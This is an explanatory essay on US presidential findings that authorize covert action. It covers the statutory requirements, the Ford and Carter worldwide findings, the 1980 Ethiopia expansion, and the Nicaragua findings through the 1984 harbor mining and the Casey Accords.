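# Broad standing presidential findings and the covert operations carried out under them

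## How a presidential finding authorizes covert action

A presidential finding is a US president's written decision to authorize a covert action. Covert action is an attempt by the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions in another country while hiding its role. It can include secretly paying a foreign political party, arming rebels or spreading unsigned propaganda. Since 1974 Congress has forbidden the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to spend money on such work until the president has made a finding. Since 1991 the rule has applied to every department and agency.

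Some findings cover one operation in one country. Others state a broad aim, carry no end date, and for years authorize operations that nobody had planned when the president signed them. These can be called "standing findings," though no statute uses the term. The best-known example is a memorandum that President George W. Bush signed on September 17, 2001, six days after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States.

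Under a standing finding, an operation can take place years after the president's decision. Whether it gets a separate review in between depends partly on law and partly on the executive branch's own rules. A separate review here means a new decision about a particular operation by someone outside the unit that will carry it out. Past standing findings differ a good deal in how much separate review the later steps received, and that record is the best guide to what a standing finding on threats from artificial intelligence would let agencies do.

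### What counts as covert action

Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The activity itself can be visible. Blowing up a bridge in full view of a city can be covert action if the U.S. government intends to deny having done it. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) distinguishes this from clandestine activity, where the government hides the event as well as the sponsor.

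The definition has four exclusions, and they matter because work that falls inside one needs no finding. They cover:

- activities whose primary purpose is to gather intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, operational security and administration
- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support to them
- traditional law enforcement by US law enforcement agencies, and routine support to it
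- routine support to other agencies' overt activities abroad

Whether an activity requires a finding depends partly on whether it counts as "traditional" diplomatic or military activity. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the 1991 bill, *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991), classifies lending a safe house for a meeting between US and foreign officials as routine support to diplomacy. It does not count the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran as diplomacy, although some officials had described them that way. Under the report's criteria, a military activity is traditional if a US commander directs it, hostilities are under way or the top leadership has approved planning for them, and the government will acknowledge its role in the operation as a whole. An unacknowledged military operation with no such hostilities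 under way or planned is covert action and requires a presidential finding.

### From Hughes-Ryan to the 1991 statute

Congress first regulated covert action by statute in 1974, after revelations about secret military operations in Southeast Asia and other intelligence activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* (2011). The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of that year barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president personally found that "each such operation" was important to national security.

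The amendment applied only to the CIA and set out no procedure for the president's approval, so a president could approve an operation orally. Although the phrase "each such operation" suggests one finding per operation, Presidents Ford and Carter signed "worldwide" findings that covered whole classes of activity. The Memorandum of Notification (MON), the document that now updates a finding, grew out of that practice.

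In 1980 Congress required the executive to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of covert actions, normally in advance. In 1981 President Reagan's Executive Order 12333 extended the finding requirement beyond the CIA, but only as executive policy, which a later president could have withdrawn. Reagan's officials later sold arms to Iran in secret and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, in what became known as the Iran-Contra affair.

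Congress took several years to respond. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign a first version of the bill in November 1990, mainly because one sentence counted any request that a foreign government or private citizen conduct a covert action as a covert action itself. Congress changed that language, and the bill became law on August 14, 1991. In their report on the *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, the House and Senate negotiators listed nine requirements that no statute had imposed before, most of them about the finding itself.

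### What a finding must contain

The president must determine that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. The Senate committee explained in its report that it chose "identifiable" to stop presidents from writing vague objectives or inventing them after the fact. It is doubtful that the word restrains presidents much, since the committee conceded in the same report that US foreign policy interests are so broad that almost any covert operation abroad would serve some objective. Defeating terrorism, for example, is an identifiable objective with no natural end.

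A finding must be in writing unless the United States has to act immediately and there is no time to prepare a document. In that case, the president may approve the action orally, but someone must make a written record of the decision at the time. The president must then turn it into a written finding as soon as possible, within 48 hours at the latest. The Senate committee wanted to prevent a subordinate from claiming later, without evidence, that the president had approved the action.

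Apart from that 48-hour window, a finding cannot authorize anything that has already happened. Before the president signs, agencies may plan an operation and gather intelligence to see whether it is feasible, but they may not start it.

The finding must name each department, agency or entity that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. The Senate committee wanted the finding to name only the highest-level organization, so "Department of Defense" would cover any unit inside that department. The finding must also state whether the government expects to use outsiders, such as a foreign government or private parties beyond US control, but it need not identify them.

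A finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or of any US statute. The text does not mention treaties or international law. The Senate committee added that some statutes do not apply to the CIA, and that limits on the Defense Department's open arms transfers, for example, would not cover covert CIA transfers under a finding, even if the weapons came from the Defense Department.

No covert action may aim to influence politics, public opinion or the media inside the United States. Since 2014, the president has also had to keep a written plan for responding if an activity leaks. The law requires a plan for each "type of activity", so one plan can cover many operations. Section 3094 enforces these requirements by barring agencies from spending any funds on a covert action until the president has issued the finding.

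### What a finding may leave out

Section 3093 does not require a finding to have an end date or to name a country, a person or group to act against, or the operations that agencies will carry out. A finding that authorized the CIA to disrupt a certain kind of threat anywhere in the world, for as long as the threat lasted, could meet every condition above.

The statute's text shows that Congress expected findings to outlive the operations first planned under them. The phrase "a covert action" could suggest that Congress had single operations in mind, but the definition covers an "activity or activities", and one subsection deals with new undertakings under a finding the president has already approved. Congress tried to control how the executive would report these later steps.

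Presidents have sometimes imposed tighter limits on themselves. Reagan's White House did so in 1987 in National Security Decision Directive 286, which set the procedure for approving and reviewing covert actions. Each proposed finding had to come with a statement of the actions authorized, the resources required and the risks. A committee of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, had to review every covert action at least once a calendar year. A finding and all its memoranda of notification lapsed once the agency had received notice, unless the president approved the finding's continuation in writing within 30 days of that review or ordered otherwise.

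That is close to an expiry date, since the authority ended if the president did nothing. Congress did not copy the rule into the 1991 statute. A president can replace a directive like NSDD-286 without a vote, and the released text of *Covert Action* (2017), the CIA's internal regulation on the subject (AR 2-3), cites a different directive, from January 1993, among its authorities. Executive Order 12333 requires a "periodic" NSC review of ongoing covert actions. The regulation's account of this review includes no deadline and no rule that a finding expires if nobody renews it.

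### Who advises, who decides and who hears

Only the president can authorize a covert action. The CIA normally carries it out, but another agency may do so if the president determines that it is more likely to succeed. The armed forces may also carry out covert action during a declared war or a period covered by a report to Congress under the War Powers Resolution.

Before the president decides, the NSC must consider each proposed covert action and send the president a recommendation, including any dissents. The NSC may not run operations itself. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies as a group, oversees covert action programs and advises the president and the NSC on them. The CIA director still communicates directly with the president about covert action.

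The president must report a finding to the congressional intelligence committees in writing as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins. The Senate committee described the committees' advice as a substitute for the public debate that would normally come before a major step in foreign policy. But Senator Howard Baker secured a provision in the 1980 law making clear that Congress has no power to approve or veto a covert action in advance.

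The president can limit who in Congress is notified of a finding, or delay the notice. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may notify only eight people, known as the Gang of Eight: the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees and the party leaders of both chambers. The president must give written reasons and, within 180 days, either give all committee members access to the finding or explain to the eight why access must stay restricted. In the meantime, the other committee members get only a general description.

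The president may also give no advance notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion". Nobody has settled how long that can be. In a 1986 memorandum, the Justice Department claimed "virtually unfettered discretion" for the president. Both committees rejected the claim, and President George H. W. Bush promised notice "within a few days" while reserving a constitutional right to wait longer. The 48-hour rule limits how long the president can take to put an oral decision in writing, but sets no deadline for telling Congress.

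Control of funding gives the committees some leverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that a new covert action usually draws on a CIA contingency reserve that Congress has already funded, so the agency can begin without asking for new money. But the executive generally has to request money each year to refill the reserve, and unhappy committees can refuse. They can also write limits into the secret annex to the annual intelligence bill, if the majority agrees. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden complained that the committee's majority had declined in May 2026 to consider his two amendments to the annex about activities he found deeply troubling. Whether those activities were covert actions is not public.

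### A new operation under an old finding

When an agency that already has a finding wants to do something it has not done before, the law classifies the proposal roughly as follows.

1. Is it covert action at all? If it falls within one of the four exclusions, the covert action rules drop away and other reporting rules apply.
2. Does the existing finding cover it? If the plan needs a power the finding does not grant, or a significant role for an agency the finding does not name, the old authority is not enough. The president must sign a new finding or amend the old one.
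3. If the finding does cover it, is it a "significant undertaking"? If so, the president must ensure that the committees, or the Gang of Eight where limited notice applies, hear of it in writing, in the same manner as for a finding.
4. If the finding covers it and it is not significant, the agency can go ahead on the old signature. The committees may still learn of it, because agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of all covert actions and must answer their requests for information, subject to due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods. But the statute requires no specific written notice in advance.

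Subsection (d) of section 3093 requires later steps to be reported. It distinguishes a "significant change in a previously approved covert action" from a "significant undertaking pursuant to a previously approved finding". The Senate committee explained in 1991 that in a significant change the president widens the scope of the finding so that agencies can do more, while in a significant undertaking the president authorizes a major activity that the finding already allowed. Undertakings matter more for a standing finding, because its very broad wording rarely needs widening.

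Congress left "significant" undefined for nineteen years, even though the CIA's mining of Nicaraguan harbors had set off a fight over the reporting of later steps back in 1984. In 2010, amid complaints that the executive had overused Gang of Eight notice, it added six factors for the president to consider. They ask whether the activity:

- carries a significant risk that people will die
- requires an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations
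- uses up significant funds or other resources
- triggers the separate notice rule for intelligence spending in section 3094, for example by drawing on the CIA's reserve
- creates a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods
- would foreseeably risk serious damage to diplomatic relations if it leaked

In its 2023 summary, the Congressional Research Service treats most of these factors as triggers, so that a significant risk to life would by itself oblige the president to inform the committees. The U.S. Code provides only that the president "shall consider" them. It makes no single factor decisive and sets no threshold in dollars or lives. The president and the president's subordinates make the judgment, and section 3093 gives no court or committee the power to overrule them. A committee must also learn of the operation before it can dispute their decision.

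The factors also apply unevenly to standing findings. The one about expanding authorities matters much less when the original grant is broad, because new steps go beyond it less often. The one about loss of life should matter just as much however broad the finding is, but the statute does not define what counts as a single undertaking. A CIA campaign of lethal strikes is surely a significant undertaking, but the executive is left to decide whether the fortieth strike is a new undertaking or part of the original one.

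### When the president signs a Memorandum of Notification

Section 3093 requires notice to the congressional committees but does not mention the Memorandum of Notification (MON), the form this notice takes "in most cases" according to the CIA regulation. The regulation defines an MON as a determination by the president that documents a significant change or a significant undertaking. An MON can therefore change or end the authority that a finding creates for a covert action, or record a major new step under it.

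Read literally, subsection (d) requires the president to ensure that Congress is told. An MON also requires a decision by the president. Under NSDD-286, an MON went through the same approval procedure as a finding, with NSC members commenting and dissenting before the president signed. Under rules like those, people outside the CIA separately review any operation that gets an MON. Without an MON, the original finding may be the only higher-level approval an operation has.

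NSDD-286 and the 2017 regulation, written thirty years apart, use nearly the same words to describe when a memorandum of notification (MON) is needed. Both list a substantial change in the means of carrying out a finding or in the level of resources, assets or activity, and a significant change in operating conditions, the countries involved or the risks. Both also call for an MON to cancel a finding, or to modify one when circumstances have changed.

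The executive's own list of occasions goes beyond the statute's six factors by including a move into a new country. Its newer wording is softer, however, on substantial changes. Under NSDD-286, officials "shall" submit an MON to the president when such a change is proposed. In the CIA's version, an MON "may be issued" to document the change, and the word "required" applies only to modifying or canceling a finding. This could be loose drafting, since the regulation elsewhere repeats the statutory duty to notify Congress of significant changes. It could also leave officials some room to decide that a change is not substantial enough for an MON. The CIA blacked out the pages on how it reviews proposed findings and MONs before releasing the regulation, so it is not public who in the agency first makes that decision.

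These rules look settled for now. Congress last amended section 3093 in December 2023, to correct a single word. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed no change to the section in its August 2026 report on the next intelligence bill.

### Two invented operations

A hypothetical finding authorizes the CIA to disrupt the smuggling of nuclear material by criminal networks abroad. It names no country, no end date, and no agency other than the CIA. For two years, officers in two countries plant forged messages that make smugglers and their buyers distrust one another.

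The CIA then proposes to blow up a smuggler's warehouse in a third country, with Army helicopter crews flying the team in. This plainly needs a memorandum of notification (MON), which the president must sign before the helicopters leave. People could die, the local government would be furious if it found out, and the means have changed from forgery to explosives. Even without those reasons, using Army crews would require an MON because the finding does not name the Department of Defense.

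The CIA might instead want to send the same kind of forged messages to a network in a fourth country, with the same officers and no extra money. Its lawyers could argue that no MON is necessary because the finding has no geographic limit, forgery is an established method under it, and nobody expects violence. However, the CIA's own regulation lists a new country as an occasion for a MON, and smugglers sometimes kill a partner they believe has cheated them. If the officials weighing the proposal still judge the danger slight and the new country unremarkable, the operation can go ahead under the two-year-old finding without the president signing anything new.

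## Worldwide findings under Presidents Ford and Carter

Standing authority for covert action predates the presidential finding. In December 1955, President Eisenhower's National Security Council issued NSC 5412/2, a directive that stayed in force until February 1970. *The President's Office*, a chapter in the Church Committee's 1976 Senate report on the intelligence agencies, quotes its main terms. The quoted aims, none of which names a country, include creating problems for "International Communism" and weakening Communist parties. The CIA was to pursue them through methods ranging from propaganda to sabotage and support for guerrillas.

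A small group of senior officials from the White House, the State and Defense Departments and the CIA was supposed to control what the agency did with this authority. It was called the Special Group, then the 303 Committee and finally the 40 Committee. But the CIA director decided which projects the group saw, and had no fixed criteria for choosing them until March 1963. The group then settled on informal criteria, including a project's risk, chance of exposure and political sensitivity. The CIA adopted a cost threshold of $25,000.

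The State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, an official history of how presidents approved covert action, repeats the Church Committee's estimate that the CIA had undertaken several thousand projects since 1961 and that the group responsible for reviewing them had considered only 14 percent case by case. For the 40 Committee, which sat under Nixon and Ford, the figure was about 25 percent. The note describes the projects that the 303 Committee did not review as low-risk and low-cost. William Daugherty (2004), a former CIA officer, likewise writes in *Executive Secrets*, his history of covert action, that the agency had standing authority to run "routine" programs as long as they fitted the president's foreign policy.

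At least one major operation also escaped review. In 1970 Nixon bypassed the 40 Committee and told the CIA director to promote a military coup in Chile.

The Church Committee found that by the later Nixon years, proposals that did reach the reviewing committee went to members by courier, and the members usually approved them by phone. They still met in person for major new ventures, including nine times in 1975 over Angola. When officials did examine a proposal, they could make a real difference. The State Department cites a 1967 CIA memorandum recording that the 303 Committee questioned and amended CIA plans, and sometimes refused them over the director's protests.

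### Ford's answer to Hughes-Ryan

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 fitted this system badly. Taken literally, it would have required a presidential finding for "each such operation", however small. It also covered much more than what most people would call covert action, because it exempted only operations "intended solely for obtaining necessary intelligence".

In March 1979, officials disagreed about how broadly to read "solely." The minutes of a White House committee stated that no finding was needed for a joint CIA and National Security Agency program to help a foreign partner improve its interception of communications. A Justice Department lawyer objected in a memorandum filed as *Minutes of the March 6, 1979 SCC Meeting* (1979). The lawyer argued that intelligence could not be the program's sole purpose, because the National Security Agency's director had told the meeting that the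 United States did not expect to get much intelligence from it. On this reading, even technical help to a friendly service required a presidential finding.

Late in the Ford administration, officials began writing "worldwide" findings, each covering a whole class of operations, so that they could comply with the amendment without sending the president every project. Daugherty explains that the amendment gave no guidance on what form a finding should take, and that Ford's worldwide findings dealt with threats that crossed borders, such as terrorism, drug trafficking and hostile intelligence services. The State Department instead describes worldwide findings as covering lower-risk operations. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, since an operation against a terrorist group can be very dangerous, and neither source explains how Ford's officials decided which operations qualified.

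In February 1976, Ford also replaced the 40 Committee with the Operations Advisory Group, which had to hold formal meetings on covert action. The secretaries of state and defense were themselves members, so major proposals now went to more senior officials. The president's signature covered minor proposals without his having to review each one.

### Carter's second layer of approval

President Carter began by reviewing the covert action programs he had inherited. In January 1977 a working group asked whether each approved program still served US policy, what it had achieved and what would happen if it ended. One program covertly supported publications aimed at readers in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review reports that nobody had recently carried out a comprehensive review of that program's objectives, even though Nixon had required annual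 reviews of approved operations since 1969. The group still thought the program worth keeping, and Carter continued it on condition that officials review its scope and methods.

Carter also kept the worldwide findings, and his administration added a system of further approvals under them. The Special Coordination Committee (SCC), the cabinet-level NSC committee that replaced Ford's group, headed this system. The State Department describes the arrangement roughly as follows:

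| Document | What it covered | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide finding | Lower-risk work toward a broad policy goal, in any country where the CIA had the means | The president |
| "Perspectives" paper | The themes to stress in pursuit of one policy goal under the finding | The CIA drafted it and the State Department cleared it |
| Memorandum of Notification (MON) | A riskier, much costlier or more geographically specific operation under the finding | The CIA and the State Department, then the SCC or its working group |
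| New finding | An entirely new covert action | The president |

Work in the worldwide category relied on the CIA's existing agents and contacts, including its relationships with foreign intelligence services. The category also included some routine training and purchasing for foreign partners or other US agencies, a kind of help the Justice Department thought required a finding.

A Perspectives paper turned the broad goal into instructions. The CIA judged whether the work was feasible and how risky it was. The State Department weighed the diplomatic risks and checked that the plan fit overall foreign policy. Once both had agreed on the text, it went to CIA posts abroad, which had to report periodically on what they had achieved. At first, no paper had to go to the SCC or the president.

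The State Department's clearance counts as a separate review, since diplomats had no part in carrying out the work and had their own reasons to object. But they cleared only themes, so a CIA officer could rely on a paper approved months earlier to plant a particular article in a particular newspaper, as long as the article kept to the theme and the risk stayed low. How often the department refused to clear a paper, or made the CIA rewrite one, is not public.

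A propaganda campaign about Angola gives some idea of how much activity a single approval could start. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Congress had barred paramilitary involvement there in 1976. The Carter administration chose to use publicity against the Cuban troops in the country. Carter signed a separate finding for the campaign on November 8, 1977, but the methods were those of the worldwide category. According to a February 1978 CIA progress report, *Memorandum From the Central Intelligence Agency*, the finding directed the agency to use its media contacts, agents of influence and foreign partners to publicize Soviet and Cuban activities in Angola, and to "take other actions" for the same purpose.

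Within about three months the CIA had placed 219 unattributed items in the press and broadcast media of 50 countries. By March 10 the count had reached 267. The agency had also briefed 99 foreign officials and other contacts in 43 countries. China's state news agency repeated one of the items, a front-page editorial. The CIA credited the campaign with considerable influence, but it may have had a motive for doing so. According to the covering note, members of the SCC disagreed about the value of the agency's standing network of contacts, and the report made "a good case" for it. The committee received only a tally and a few examples, after the items had appeared.

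None of this was violent, and a cabinet committee would probably have gained little by reading 219 articles in advance. The problem with the arrangement was that the CIA, which drafted both Perspectives and MONs, was probably the first to decide when an operation had become risky enough to need an MON. The CIA director had also decided which projects to submit to the old committees.

### Narrower wording after 1978

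Congress was uneasy about the breadth of the Ford findings. Daugherty writes that Carter responded by merging them into one "Omnibus Finding," which covered the same issues but described the permitted operations and their limits more narrowly. Carter relied on it heavily at first.

From 1978 the president also had to approve each new activity in the worldwide category, as a line item added to the existing worldwide finding. Perspectives papers continued, according to a State Department note, but only to fill in the details. The change tightened presidential control, because two agencies could previously settle a new theme between themselves under wording the president had already approved. How much it tightened control depends on how specific the line items were, and the note includes no examples.

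President Carter issued a finding on June 7, 1978. The House intelligence committee heard the details a week later, and its oversight subcommittee spent three and a quarter hours on the finding on June 19. The CIA's *Briefing of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (1978) sets out the members' concerns in subparagraphs keyed to the parts of the finding, which would fit a document made up of separate items. But the CIA withheld those subparagraphs, and the released text does not identify the finding's subject. It is unknown whether the members' questions changed anything.

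Carter also signed more findings on single countries. For example, the State Department's *Presidential Finding* on Honduras, from April 1980, authorized a program that cost $500,000. A CIA officer had briefed the staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on it by April 23. Daugherty counts three types of findings in use by the end of Carter's term: the Omnibus Finding, worldwide findings on particular cross-border issues, and findings on one country or subject.

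The intelligence committees still worried about the wording. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, later wrote that an operation can grow a long way under a broad finding, whereas a narrow one forces the CIA to go back to the president whenever the scope changes. Congress was wary of broad findings because "they can easily be abused". Daugherty accepts the basic point but thinks the danger is smaller than it sounds, because the White House is more likely than the CIA to want a program changed and Congress receives MONs just as it receives findings.

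His reply is only partly convincing. It works for changes that lead someone to write an MON, but Turner was describing growth that the original wording already allows, and in that case the agency may conclude that it has no change to report. The reply also doesn't help much if the pressure to expand comes from the White House, because the reviewing committee is there too.

### Ethiopia, 1980

The declassified papers on Ethiopia document one such expansion almost day by day. The finding covered only one country, so it was narrower than the worldwide findings, but its wording was still broad.

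In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski recommended a finding on Ethiopia to Carter in April 1980, along with other covert action proposals. He called them "all modest" and wrote that they would "entail little risk and no great expense". The finding, dated April 16, authorized the CIA to foster opposition to the pro-Soviet character of Mengistu Haile Mariam's government. Among other things, the agency could contact and support "appropriate elements" in the government, the opposition and "other pertinent sectors in Ethiopia and abroad".

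By October the CIA wanted to expand the program by setting up a group of exiled former ministers, diplomats, professors and other professionals, with a dozen principals and about 15 assistants. The group would develop moderate policies for Ethiopia and look for sympathizers in key posts inside the country. Only a few members would know that the CIA was behind it. Over two years the group would cost more than twice as much as the rest of the Ethiopia program, and it had not been among the options the SCC considered in March.

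The agency maintained that the April finding already covered all this. According to the attachment to *Memorandum From the Deputy Director for Operations, Central Intelligence Agency (McMahon)*, the CIA sent SCC members an MON on October 24 saying it would go ahead unless someone objected by the close of business on October 31. The State Department objected because the text read as though the aim were to destabilize Mengistu's government. On November 7, officials from State, Justice, the NSC and the CIA met and agreed that the plan was an expansion "within the scope of the existing finding". The CIA then revised the MON to make clear that it was not seeking to overthrow Mengistu.

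People outside the CIA reviewed the new operation before it began, and the State Department secured a written limit on its purpose. That limit could have helped restrain officers later if they had been tempted to go further. But the plan for the exile group went ahead as proposed, and the review process favored the CIA because silence from the other departments would have counted as consent.

McMahon sent the MON to the CIA director for release to the committee. It records that the SCC authorized the operation but mentions no new decision by Carter. The written rules did not require officials to submit such a memorandum to the president until Reagan's 1987 directive, NSDD-286.

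The CIA had already concluded that the finding's language covered the plan. It said it was notifying the committee because of the cost and because the SCC had not seen the idea in March. A cheaper operation under the same language, or one that had been on the March list, might not have led to a memorandum.

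## The 1981 Nicaragua finding and the mining of the harbors

The CIA planned an exile group of fewer than thirty members for Ethiopia. Officials soon faced the question again of whether an old finding covered a new plan, this time involving a rebel army of several thousand in Nicaragua.

The left-wing Sandinista movement took power in Nicaragua in 1979. President Reagan's officials believed that Cuba was arming the new government and that some of the weapons were reaching rebels in El Salvador. On March 9, 1981, Reagan signed a finding on Central America. Its aim, according to Brown University's list of declassified Iran-Contra documents, was "to counter foreign-sponsored subversion and terrorism". On December 1 he signed another, which authorized a paramilitary campaign.

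### One paragraph for a war

The December finding is one paragraph long, plus a line each for scope and purpose. In the declassified text of Reagan's *Finding Pursuant to Section 662 of The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961* (1981), the scope is "Central America" and the purpose is to "support and conduct" paramilitary operations against Nicaragua. The public part does not mention El Salvador or arms shipments, and it sets no end date or limit on the size of the force. The government blacked out words in the middle of the purpose line and after it, so the full text may contain a limit.

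By the end of 1981, the administration was describing a much narrower aim to the intelligence committees in Congress. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional committees that later investigated the scandal, says the administration claimed to be aiding the Nicaraguan rebels, the contras, only to stop weapons from reaching El Salvador. Representative Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, wrote to CIA director William Casey that December with concerns about how many insurgents the United States would support, whether it would control them and whether they might set off fighting between Nicaragua and Honduras.

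HISTORY.com's *President Reagan gives CIA authority to establish the Contras* (2009) puts the initial force at 500 men with a budget of $19 million, under a directive that Reagan signed two weeks before the finding. The force later grew to nearly 7,000, according to US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Nicaragua 1982-88*. This growth did not require any change to the finding's released wording.

### Did the finding cover Pastora?

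In April 1982 Edén Pastora, a former Sandinista commander, declared war on the government he had helped bring to power. Casey wanted to back him, but Pastora insisted on fighting in southern Nicaragua, so arming him would do little to stop weapons from reaching El Salvador, to the north.

Casey's deputy, Admiral Bobby Inman, objected that the plan was unsound and that the finding did not authorize it. Casey proceeded anyway. Inman retired at the end of June, and the CIA supported Pastora under the unchanged finding.

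Donald Gregg, who handled covert action on the NSC staff, agreed with Inman about the finding. On July 12 he proposed a new one, warning that "additional actions not covered by previous authority are now being proposed". To Gregg, the rationale of the 1981 finding "appeared" to be to strike at the Cuban presence in Nicaragua rather than at Sandinista units. Vice Admiral John Poindexter, military adviser to the national security adviser, disagreed. He wrote in a short handwritten note that "the earlier Finding covers it", though confirmation might be good now that officials had a better idea of where they were going. Reagan never approved Gregg's draft, according to *Iran-Contra Affair*.

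Presumably Gregg and Poindexter could both read the text withheld from the public, but they reached opposite conclusions. Poindexter's view prevailed without a ruling because the old finding stayed in force unless the president acted. This favors officials who want to expand a program, since they can carry on under the existing authority while anyone who thinks it is too narrow has to persuade the president to sign something.

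### The Boland Amendment and a second finding

By the fall of 1982, newspapers were reporting on the covert war. Congress responded with the first Boland Amendment, which passed the House 411 to 0 and became law that December. It barred the CIA and the Defense Department from giving military support to any group "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" or of provoking a military exchange between Nicaragua and Honduras.

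The word "purpose" weakened the restriction. The contras were openly fighting to overthrow the Sandinistas, but the administration could keep arming them as long as its own purpose was to stop the arms traffic. It maintained that this was its purpose, and Reagan told Congress in April 1983 that the United States did not seek to overthrow the Nicaraguan government.

Senator Patrick Leahy traveled to Central America with staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in January 1983. According to the committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1985), the trip and later briefings revealed that the program was growing beyond what the committee had understood to be its limits, and that executive officials were uncertain about its objectives. In May the committee refused to approve more money until the administration set out its aims in a new finding.

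The committee's control over money gave it influence, at least for a while. When Casey brought it an outline on August 3, members complained that it was too broad and ambitious, and he had the text revised before Reagan signed it on September 19.

According to Brown University's list, the new finding authorized "material support and guidance" to Nicaraguan resistance groups. It added the rationale of pressing the Sandinistas to negotiate a treaty with their neighbors. It also seemed to narrow the means allowed. The administration assured Congress that only nationals of third countries would receive aid for paramilitary (PM) operations, and Casey told Reagan that the finding "no longer lets us engage in PM".

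The National Security Archive's *The Iran-Contra Affair 20 Years On* (2006) describes the wording as deliberately vague enough to justify violent actions by the contras and the CIA. The *Iran-Contra Affair* committees found a more basic problem with the aim. The treaty was supposed to include free elections, which Reagan believed the Sandinistas would lose, so only the prospect of military defeat would make them sign. Almost any attack could therefore count as pressure to negotiate.

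Congress also capped contra funding at $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year and barred the CIA from covering a shortfall from its contingency reserve. The agency had already looked for a way around such limits. In July 1983, acting under the finding, it asked the Defense Department for $28 million in free equipment to stockpile for the contras. The department's general counsel blocked most of the request by concluding that a free transfer would break the law on payments between agencies. The CIA received only three surplus Cessna aircraft free.

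### Mines in the harbors

With the money likely to run out, an interagency group recommended trying to "bring the Nicaragua situation to a head in 1984". On January 6, 1984, Reagan and his advisers agreed that the program should go ahead with "stepped up intensity". Speedboat attacks had already begun the previous fall. Three magnetic mines were laid at Sandino harbor on January 7, and more were laid at Corinto on February 29.

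The mines damaged nine vessels in three ports, killed two people and injured fifteen, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Iran Contra Affair* (2022). Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North of the NSC staff co-wrote a March 2 memorandum, included on Brown University's list, that describes operations designed to "severely disrupt the flow" of trade.

Officials outside the CIA had reviewed at least some of this activity. Vice President George H. W. Bush chaired a committee that recommended the mining in 1983, according to an independent counsel's assessment described in beSpacific's *National Security Archives*. North wrote up every significant operation, and some trivial ones, in memoranda for National Security Adviser Robert McFarlane to take to the president. Reagan personally approved 3,000 more weapons for the contras.

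So the mining had a separate review at the highest level, but the reviewers wanted the program to escalate, and North, who carried the CIA's proposals to the White House, was one of its keenest advocates. He frequently wrote that the actions he recommended were within the September finding. The *Iran-Contra Affair* committees thought he could argue this because paramilitary action can serve both a diplomatic aim and a military victory. The mining is harder to reconcile with what Casey had told Reagan about the finding's limits. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Senate committee's vice chairman, later described American mines laid from an American ship under American command. Foreign crews might have satisfied the promise about third-country nationals, but the United States was no longer just supporting someone else's war.

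### One sentence in a two-hour meeting

By its own account, the CIA briefed the House committee about the mining on January 31 and the Senate committee on March 8. It did not publicly acknowledge its part in the mining until mid-April, when it was trying to show that it had kept the committees informed (The New York Times, 1984).

According to Moynihan, the senators heard one unusually obscure sentence about the mining during a two-hour meeting on March 8. Casey substantially repeated it at a meeting on March 13. The committee's published account does not quote the sentence. Even a clear one would have come two months after the first mines were laid, although the law required advance notice.

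Senator Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman, spent almost two weeks defending extra contra funding on the Senate floor without knowing about the mines. The Senate approved the funding on April 5. In a letter to Casey dated April 9, Goldwater (1984) wrote that he was "pissed off" to learn that the president had approved the mining. Casey gave the committee its first formal presentation on the operation the next day, and the Senate then voted 84 to 12 for a nonbinding resolution against funding it.

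Casey at first continued to defend the agency, telling CIA employees in an April 12 bulletin that it had "fully met all statutory requirements" for notifying the committees about the Nicaragua program, in letter and in spirit. McFarlane said the same day that the committees had received every important detail. Moynihan announced on April 15 that he would resign as vice chairman.

Casey's version had some support. Senator Jake Garn rejected the committee's conclusion that Casey had failed to notify it, and Leahy, who voted for the resolution, said in the television interview *Nicaragua (Mining)* that he had felt adequately informed. But on April 26 Casey apologized "profoundly" to the committee and accepted its judgment that it had not been adequately informed in time, which makes the claim in the bulletin hard to defend. Moynihan withdrew his resignation.

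The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 left some room for argument over whether the CIA had to report the mining separately. It required advance notice of "any significant anticipated intelligence activity", a term that included each covert action operation. Goldwater treated the mining as an operation that needed its own notice. Casey's bulletin referred to notice of the Nicaragua program, which the committees had known about since 1981. If the law required notice only of the program as a whole, the CIA could claim to have given it years before the mining began.

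### The Casey Accords

On June 6, 1984, Casey, Goldwater and Moynihan signed written procedures to settle the point, with Reagan's approval. In the agreement, which became known as the Casey Accords, the executive branch accepted that a step within an ongoing program could itself require prior notice. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence lists factors that could make it significant enough:

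- political sensitivity
- the potential for adverse consequences
- an effect on the scope of the program
- the involvement of US personnel
- approval by the president, or by anyone more senior than routine work required

The mining would have met nearly all of these factors. The last was probably the most useful, because it linked notice to whether a plan had gone to the president. Officials could check that, and a plan that had gone to him was hard to call routine. The committee could also tell the CIA director which other kinds of activity it wanted to hear about in each program, and it would get a full briefing on all covert actions once a year.

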